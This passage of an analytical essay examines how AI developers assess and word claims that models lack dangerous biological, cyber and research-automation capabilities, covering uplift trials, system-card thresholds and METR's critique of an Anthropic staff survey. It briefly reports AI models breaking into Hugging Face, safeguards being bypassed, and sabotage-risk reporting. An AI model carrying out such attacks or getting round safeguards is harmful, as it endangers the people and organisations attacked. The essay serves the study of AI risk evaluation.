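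Reflection AI, which releases its models' weights, drew too strong a conclusion from a null result in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the trial, 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and a single Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. The company notes that the difference between the groups is not statistically significant and that the trial is only one input to its assessment, but it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

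The trial cannot show this, because no group worked without a model. It compares two models, and both could have helped. The groups were also very small, with ten people each. With one non-zero score in ten, the exact 95% interval for the share of such users who would score above zero with Beam reaches about 45%. Reflection AI treats the Kimi user with the high score as an outlier that blurs the averages, but someone worried about rare, determined attackers would want to know most about that participant.

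### Later models and other tasks

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Most of the trial took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, which participants received on the 28th day. Whether the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, improvements in written advice might not have helped much. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which is consistent with a lack of manual skill.

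Bad advice was another cause. Hong and colleagues saw that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' transcripts. They report that the 2026 models give more accurate advice of this kind than the mid-2025 models. Better advice may not help novices finish more experiments, and only a new trial could show whether it does. But bad advice is now less of a barrier, so the novices' failure does not establish a limit on what people could do with a later model.

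Trials of this kind are always somewhat out of date. Hong's results came out six months after the last session. In medicine, where randomised trials of language models are more common, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices solve biology problems on a computer, using models from the same period as Hong's, including some of the same ones. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of Hong's. The two ratios measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer that ran only one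 of these studies would get a very different impression depending on which it chose.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. The novices were not using everything the models could do, and a more skilled user might get more from them. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture.

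### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to replace intuition about proxies with measurement. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers, for things such as the expertise and the tools it takes and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score $S$, and a curve turns $S$ into the probability that the proxy is valid:

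$$P(\text{valid}\mid S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)}}$$

A proxy is "valid" here if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target. In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The calculated similarity between the two is 0.78, and the calculated probability that the proxy is valid is 0.88.

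Vaccaro and colleagues make clear that all of these values are illustrative. They assume $\beta_0=0.75$ and $\beta_1=1.59$, and with those constants even two tasks with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. Most of the reassuring 0.88 therefore comes from the assumed constants rather than from the tasks' similarity. The standard of validity is also low, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, while elsewhere in the paper they ask for 25%.

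The constants could be estimated from real data, but that would require measuring uplift on many pairs of tasks. Nobody can safely do that for the most dangerous targets, so the plan is to check the predictions on safe tasks first and then extend them. Even with constants based on real data, the formula gives the same similarity whichever of the two tasks is the proxy, while necessity and sufficiency depend on direction. A high similarity score might show that models which improve at one task tend to improve at the other, but it wouldn't show that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the harm.

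### From capability to risk

Even a perfect proxy would only reveal what a model can do. To estimate the harm that its release would add, one also has to know who would use it and how often. Let $N$ be the number of people who attempt the harm, $k$ the number of tries each of them makes, $q$ the chance that a try succeeds, and $L$ the loss from each success. With subscript 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it, the expected added harm is

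$$\Delta R = L\,(N_1k_1q_1-N_0k_0q_0).$$

In an invented case, 2,000 fraudsters each hold 500 conversations a year, and a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. This model would fail any test that required it to succeed at least half the time, but it would add 2,000 victims a year. A far more persuasive model that raised the rate to 30% would add only about 30 victims if ten fraudsters used it for ten conversations each. The weaker model does more damage because more people use it more often. A useful model may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried fraud.

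A trial with novices cannot show how attackers' skill changes $q$. Trained people can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason AI systems have helped expert researchers more than they helped the novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise notes that uplift may depend on what users already know. But the model may also add less for experts, because they can do more without it. Paid volunteers who work fixed hours may also give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

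Safeguards lower $q_1$ for ordinary customers, but how much they lower it is separate from what the model can do. The filters were off in Hong's trial. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the safeguards were on, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

New tools can raise $q_1$ after a model's release, even if the model itself doesn't change. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that have become available since their trial and make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and writing protocols. A low estimate of risk at release may not hold a year later.

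Forecasters expect risk to rise less than capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Hong's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, a quarter of the present risk grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same, because $0.25\times5+0.75=2$. These forecasts are judgements about a hypothetical result, and an association does not show how much of the extra risk the models would cause.

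### No minimum risk either

A demonstrated capability does not by itself guarantee a minimum level of risk. In the formula, $\Delta R$ is zero if nobody tries to cause the harm, or if the model only helps people do what they could already do equally well with free software. It can be negative if defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them, because fewer attacks may then succeed than would without the model.

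OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated network with the models' safeguards off and nobody watching for intruders. This proves they have the ability, but the harm to real companies depends on whether attackers can get past the safeguards and how defenders respond. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, both demonstrated an ability and was itself a harm, so we can count that harm without assuming anything further about users or safeguards.

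## What do developers assert when they say that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes its conclusions about danger in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safeguards. These conclusions can make five quite different claims. A developer that had tested a model on Make-me-say because it was worried about fraud might write any of these:

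- A score fell below a line: "The model won 10% of its games, and our pass mark is 50%."
- The model cannot do something: "The model cannot talk people out of their money."
- The risk is low: "Releasing the model will lead to very little extra fraud."
- Safeguards are not required: "Under our policy, we can release the model without a fraud filter."
- The capability cannot be ruled out: "We can't exclude the possibility that the model could talk people out of their money."

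Anyone with the test logs can check the claim about the score. The claim that the model can't do something covers every setup a fraudster could use, including those nobody tried. The claim about risk is a forecast of what happens after release. Whether safeguards are required depends on the developer's own rules, so this can change when the developer rewrites them, even if the model stays the same. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" an ability is describing its evidence, without asserting that the model has the ability or lacks it.

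To rule out an ability, a developer needs the probability that the model has it, given the test results, to be below some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{results})<\varepsilon$$

"Cannot rule out" means only that the probability that the model has the capability isn't below the developer's tolerance, $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5%. In the earlier invented example, a model that failed a test with a 10% miss rate had a 4% chance of having the capability, so the developer could rule it out. If the miss rate was 50%, the chance was 18%, and the developer could not. The same model could fail both tests. "Cannot rule out" may therefore reflect a strong model or a weak test, and it is as consistent with a probability of 18% as with one of 90%.

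Developers can blur the first two claims by writing that a model is below a "threshold". The pass mark on a test is a number, while a capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, says that none of the company's three new models "reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement". Because that threshold is a level of capability, the sentence claims that the models lack that capability, even though it sounds like a report of their test scores.

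Claims of inability can also include qualifiers that are easy to overlook. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely enable progress through "key bottleneck stages", the hardest steps in making a weapon. A model that got people past those stages half the time would fit this description, as would a model that got them past every stage except one. Someone who can try again, or who already knows how to do the remaining step, may not need consistent or complete help.

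### From test results to a low risk

The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) goes from test results to a risk rating within a few lines. For automated research, Anthropic cites evaluations in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out long software tasks to a high standard, judges the model "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields, and rates the risk "very low".

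The model's successes on software tests are evidence of a minimum level of capability, so the upper limit has to be established by other evidence. If that evidence consists of failed tests, all six conditions from coverage to stability must hold. Concluding from the upper limit that the risk is very low requires further assumptions. One is that a model that automates most but not all of the research adds little danger. Another is that little changes before the next assessment, which Anthropic expects to publish within three to six months.

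In the same table, Anthropic gives the higher risk rating to the threat with which it judges Opus 4.6 unable to help. For weapons that already exist, it credits the model with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and rates the risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it judges that the model is "not yet at the level of capability" to help even well-resourced groups, but it rates the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty".

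This is reasonable, because a novel weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19 and Anthropic regards the threat as inherently uncertain. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic had classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, to guard against known weapons, but the only measure in the table for novel weapons is continued monitoring of what models can do.

A risk rating also needs a baseline. Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the formula for added harm, a marginal assessment includes rival models in the world without the new model, which raises $N_0k_0q_0$ and lowers $\Delta R$. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low marginal risk from a very dangerous model if its rivals had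 already released something just as dangerous.

A risk rating covers only the harms that the developer chose to rate. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low for each of its four priority threats: known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated research. Ordinary cybercrime is not on that list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a cluster of attacks in which criminals who used Claude took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. These cases don't contradict the February ratings, but they would probably surprise a reader who remembered only that "the risk is low."

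Anthropic adds that its investigators found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. Criminals may have avoided those models because of the safeguards, so the lack of detected cases is little evidence of what the models could do without them.

### Anthropic's rules for ruling a threshold out

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to determine that a model lacked a dangerous capability before it could keep weaker protections. As Anthropic described the rule in May 2025, it had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

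Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated AI research ruled out if a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This assumes that the easier ability is necessary for the harder one, which is plausible, since a model that can't complete a few hours of programming is unlikely to automate AI research. If a model does reach the checkpoint, the developer needs a harder test to rule out the threshold.

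By February 2026 METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which suggests that the checkpoint was no longer very useful. Anthropic (2026) determined that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out took more subjective judgement than Anthropic would have liked. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it also published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

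Anthropic had also admitted gaps in the premises behind its earlier determinations. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, it disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but Glazunov and Brand's hacking tests had already shown how much such gaps can matter. Anthropic also wrote that its techniques did not let it confidently predict how much safety margin remained as models grew, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

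Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It explained that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because it could tell that some models were close to a threshold but not whether they had passed it. It did not think the science of evaluation could yet give "dispositive answers". Under the new version, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk from all its models together, taking its safeguards into account. Its judgement about the models' capabilities is one input to these reports.

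With this change, developers are more open about uncertainty than when they answer yes or no. They also rely more on the claim that the risk is low, which requires more premises than the other four claims and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains thresholds that need interpretation. In the February version, one threshold concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. If a model let researchers do twice as much work, but progress became only 50% faster because it also depends on computing power, the model would reach the threshold under the productivity reading but not under Anthropic's.

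### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" because the model showed "clearly superior performance" over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests.

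The evidence in that sentence is a comparison between two models, with no pass mark. Anthropic had determined that Sonnet 3.7 did not need the protections. Opus 4 did clearly better, so that finding no longer applied to it, and Anthropic had not reached a new one.

In September, Anthropic explained the same decision slightly differently. In May it had said it couldn't rule out a need for safeguards, but now it said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. The September account also cites trials in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access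 to materials and persistence.

The wording confused some readers. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter wondered how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The confusion arises partly because ASL-3 names a set of protections, while the threshold for requiring them is a level of ability. A model can have the protections without the ability, and Anthropic called its use of them "precautionary and provisional".

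It is less clear whether the precaution was voluntary. Anthropic presented it as a proactive choice and noted that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the rule it described in the same announcement required the protections for any model that the company had not yet placed sufficiently far below the threshold. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Anthropic decided on the protections in the run-up to the release. The difference matters for later models because a company can drop a voluntary measure without changing its policy.

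### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns weapons that people have already developed, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.

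Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its specific, actionable advice saved even experts substantial time. It still considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", the same rating it had given the risk from known weapons in February. Since Anthropic had more or less conceded that the model has the ability, this rating depends heavily on the classifiers and other protections. The rating is therefore not a reason to remove those protections, because the risk might be low only while they are working.

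Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025, when the company first deployed them, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, Webull reports, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. A developer's claim that a model is under stronger protections therefore needs checking too.

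Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The CB-2 finding is hard to interpret without knowing how that threshold has changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a level for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The February 2026 report describes the threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, producing novel weapons. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, to "better track the threat model of concern".

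Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but has not crossed CB-2. In February, it had based its judgement of Opus 4.6 on the model's inability to help well-resourced actors with novel weapons. By August, according to Webull, the condition not yet met was that a model be able to replace the scarce human expertise that such weapons need.

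The June sentence may not be about novel weapons specifically, so this doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier line. Helping experts is also a much lower bar than replacing them, and a company may have good reasons to prefer the higher bar. But "CB-2 not reached" in June and "not yet at the level" in February refer to different thresholds, so the two statements can't be compared on one scale.

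gentic.news argues that CB-2 is biased towards the answer "not crossed", because there is a gap between what evaluators can measure and what the threshold describes. Nobody can safely demonstrate that a model helps to make a new biological weapon, so conclusive evidence of the ability will be scarce even if the ability is there. The article proposes intermediate warning levels. In the fraud example, a developer might add safeguards as soon as a model could talk volunteers into handing over small sums, without waiting for proof that it could empty someone's bank account.

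In practice, Anthropic has not waited for CB-2 either, and introduced protections against both kinds of weapon when it released Mythos 5. Writing about the biology safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic explains that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that some legitimate medical research starts from harmful substances.

### OpenAI's wording, from "treat as" to "meets"

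OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its next models to reach High in biology. It did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. It released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had done with ChatGPT agent.

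When developers say they "decided to treat" a model as having a dangerous capability, they are reporting a choice about safeguards, which leaves open whether the model has the capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presents such a choice as a finding when it says that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

Axios was reporting on a similar step in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to evaluate "as though each new model could reach" the High level, because scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI based this forecast on a trend, before the models existed. It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity the following February.

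The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 uses both kinds of wording. OpenAI writes that it is "treating" all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them "reach" High in self-improvement. A reader who scans the ratings could assume that both are measurements.

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

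- It can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Either condition is enough for the Critical level, so OpenAI could declare that Astra had reached it by establishing one of them, but could rule it out only by showing that Astra met neither. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reports that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. But its paraphrase of the first condition mentions unknown vulnerabilities "in secure systems" and omits "many" and "all severity levels", which makes the threshold sound much lower than it is.

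A model below OpenAI's Critical threshold can still do serious damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved and that Astra is the first model it has designated Critical, so the models that carried out the attack were not Critical under its policy. "Below Critical" could therefore be a correct description of models that are able to attack a company.

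On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. While attacking these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

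In assessments led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These successes prove that Astra can carry out such attacks, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from the targets it described. If it generalised too far, some of the safeguards are unnecessary.

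OpenAI then made a claim of the third kind, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It could no longer argue that Astra was unable to cause such harm, so it relied on Astra's tendencies and on outside controls. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would get past the refusals 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors suspicious accounts and restricts access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

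By November OpenAI's wording on biology had become firmer too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for those two models, in which OpenAI says it has "determined" that both meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution.

The following table compares some of these statements.

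| Model and date | Wording | Kind of claim | Evidence cited | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Cannot rule out | Clearly better scores than Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stronger protections, provisionally |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (automated research) | "far from being able to fully automate" it; risk "very low" | Inability, then low risk | Evaluations on long software tasks | Continued monitoring |
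| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (known weapons) | CB-1 probably crossed; risk "very low but not negligible" | Ability probably present, low risk | Advice that saves experts substantial time | Classifiers, access controls, security for weights |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (novel weapons) | CB-2 not crossed | Inability | Helps well-resourced groups, but falls short of the revised threshold | Protections anyway |
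| Astra, 7 August 2026 (cyber) | "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | Cannot rule out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Pause on work without stricter security |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 (cyber) | "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Ability present | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Stronger safeguards, limited access |
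| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (biology) | Meets High | Ability present; Critical not declared | Internal and outside tests with mixed results | Safeguards, and preparations for Critical |

### What precautionary treatment concedes

When a developer applies safeguards because it can't rule out an ability, it concedes that its evidence doesn't establish inability to the standard it has set itself. It doesn't concede that the model probably has the ability. If the possible harm is large, safeguards can be worthwhile even at a very low probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is able, $L$ the expected loss if it is able and has no safeguards, $r$ the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and $c$ their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

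$$p\,r\,L>c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{c}{rL}.$$

Suppose that safeguards cost $1 million and, if a model is dangerous, would prevent half of an expected loss of $1 billion. With these invented figures, the safeguards are justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. A developer that adopts them on this reasoning shows only that it puts the probability above 0.2%. It would therefore be wrong to cite the precaution as proof that the model is dangerous, and equally wrong for the developer to drop the safeguards because proof is lacking.

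Legitimate users bear much of the burden of precautions. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some harmless work at first, including work with no obvious connection to security, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block innocent questions. Developers therefore have a reason to find out whether a precaution is necessary.

Finding out that a model has a dangerous capability is much easier than finding out that it lacks one. OpenAI established that Astra had one in less than a month, because a few real attacks were enough to show it. To show that a model lacks the capability, a developer has to establish every premise of an inability argument. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. In September it was still describing them as a precaution for a model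 whose danger it couldn't rule out. Unless the developer finds a much better test, a finding of "cannot rule out" is more likely to become "reached" than "ruled out", even for models that lack the capability.

When developers adopt one level of safeguards as a precaution, they usually also claim that the model lacks the capabilities that would require the next level. Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but mentioned in parentheses in the same announcement that it had ruled out the need for "even more advanced protections". That claim needed as much support as ruling out the need for ASL-3 would have, but it attracted far less notice. Developers don't need to make such a claim when a model has already reached the top level. As thezvi points out, OpenAI has no level above Critical in cybersecurity, so the GPT-6.2 card needs no claim about what its models can't do there.

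OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and has begun preparing for a model that crosses the level above, Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes some of the evidence on the model's more advanced abilities. In one test by the firm Sequitur Research, the model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work without help. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result in this test. Without a threshold, OpenAI cannot make even the simplest of the five claims, that the model scored below it.

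In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. They found that it "shows weakness" and struggles to combine known concepts into novel threats. They deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage. Their finding is good evidence about what that kind of user could get from the model, but an expert might get more with careful prompting and several weeks of work.

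## Do the published results support those conclusions?

Developers run or commission most of these tests and then decide what the results mean. A few outsiders have checked whether the results in the published reports support the developers' conclusions. Where they reached a verdict on a 2026 model, they agreed with the developer's conclusion but found the published reasons for it too weak.

### High scores without an explanation

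In spring 2025, the three largest developers each published biology results that looked strong, and each concluded that at least one new model was not dangerous.

OpenAI wrote that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put them over its High threshold. Its model o3 neared the maximum score on one of OpenAI's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold, without saying what score would have put it above.

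Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed just that the new model was somewhat better than the last one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores from other published work. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

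Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of its two new models, remained below the level of concern. It had written of an earlier model that one set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. It used the same set for the Claude 4 models and reported that the models scored below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier warning.

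Reed and colleagues checked all three reports against STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped write. For most tests, two of the three reviewers graded the report separately, then settled their differences with the third. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports gave all or part of the required information, though each report did so for far fewer criteria on any single test. No report gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the concrete results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

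Missing details can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which made the test, ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Developers can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of tying itself to one pass mark. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that the company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would worry it, which it could later revise. OpenAI already sets such "indicative thresholds" internally.

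A published threshold helps readers check a developer's conclusions against its results, even if they dispute the threshold or the trial. In Anthropic's two-day trial, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives a threshold of 2.8 times that score, or 70%. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, which supports treating that model as below the threshold. People using the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That range includes 70%, which fits Anthropic's statement that it couldn't rule out a need for stronger protections for Opus 4.

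Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. The post's author had earlier argued that the companies' results didn't support their claims that the models lacked these abilities. Under the new claims, safety depends on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that stops criminals from stealing the weights.

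The author found the evidence for these safeguards uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but the author points out that the model did not refuse direct requests about a nerve agent. The companies had stopped making the claim that their test results failed to support, but some had replaced it with a claim about safeguards that outsiders couldn't check.

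### Sixteen researchers and one missing answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw unpublished material as well as the report.

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On a second set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which 16 of its technical staff judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding software.

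Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR found this inaccurate. Five participants had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. Four then gave answers below the threshold. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

The other fifteen answers show less than they seem to, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all the staff had ticked it, they could each have thought the model had a 40% chance of reaching the threshold.

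METR also objected to how Anthropic ran the survey. Anthropic told people in the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether stricter protections applied, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in a heading over the main question. It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressured them, but rechecking only the alarming answers can only reduce their number. If four of the five high answers changed on a second look, some of the eleven low ones might have changed too. METR had also found in its own trials with programmers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

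METR also has two objections to the argument itself. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, assuming that models would automate AI research first. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants an argument for it. It is also unsure that ruling out full automation is enough, because AI progress could still become much faster if a model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

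METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, a word the risk report had left out. METR published a second version of its review that assumes these corrections. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but asked for no redactions. METR hopes that future reviews won't be subject to a veto.

### A true conclusion and a supported one

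METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Let $C$ be the conclusion that the risk is very low, $E$ the evidence in the risk report and $F$ the evidence that METR added. METR's view is that

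$$P(C\mid E)\ \text{is too low, although}\ P(C\mid E,F)\ \text{is high.}$$

A conclusion can be true even if the evidence given for it is poor, but results support it only to the extent that they would have been different if it were false. The survey provides little support because a model with a 40% chance of replacing a researcher could have produced the same fifteen answers as one with no chance.

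This matters even when the conclusion is true, because the developer will use the same method on its next model. A method that returns "very low" for both safe and dangerous models will eventually be wrong, and the developer won't be able to tell from the result.

The conclusion depends on months of harmless public use. METR dates that evidence to after Opus 4.6 was released, so it can't justify the decision to release the model. Public use is also better evidence about some dangers than others. Many people would notice if a model were automating an entire field of research, but a small group using it to plan an attack would try to hide what they were doing.

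### A few experts and a million tokens

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But they thought the testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

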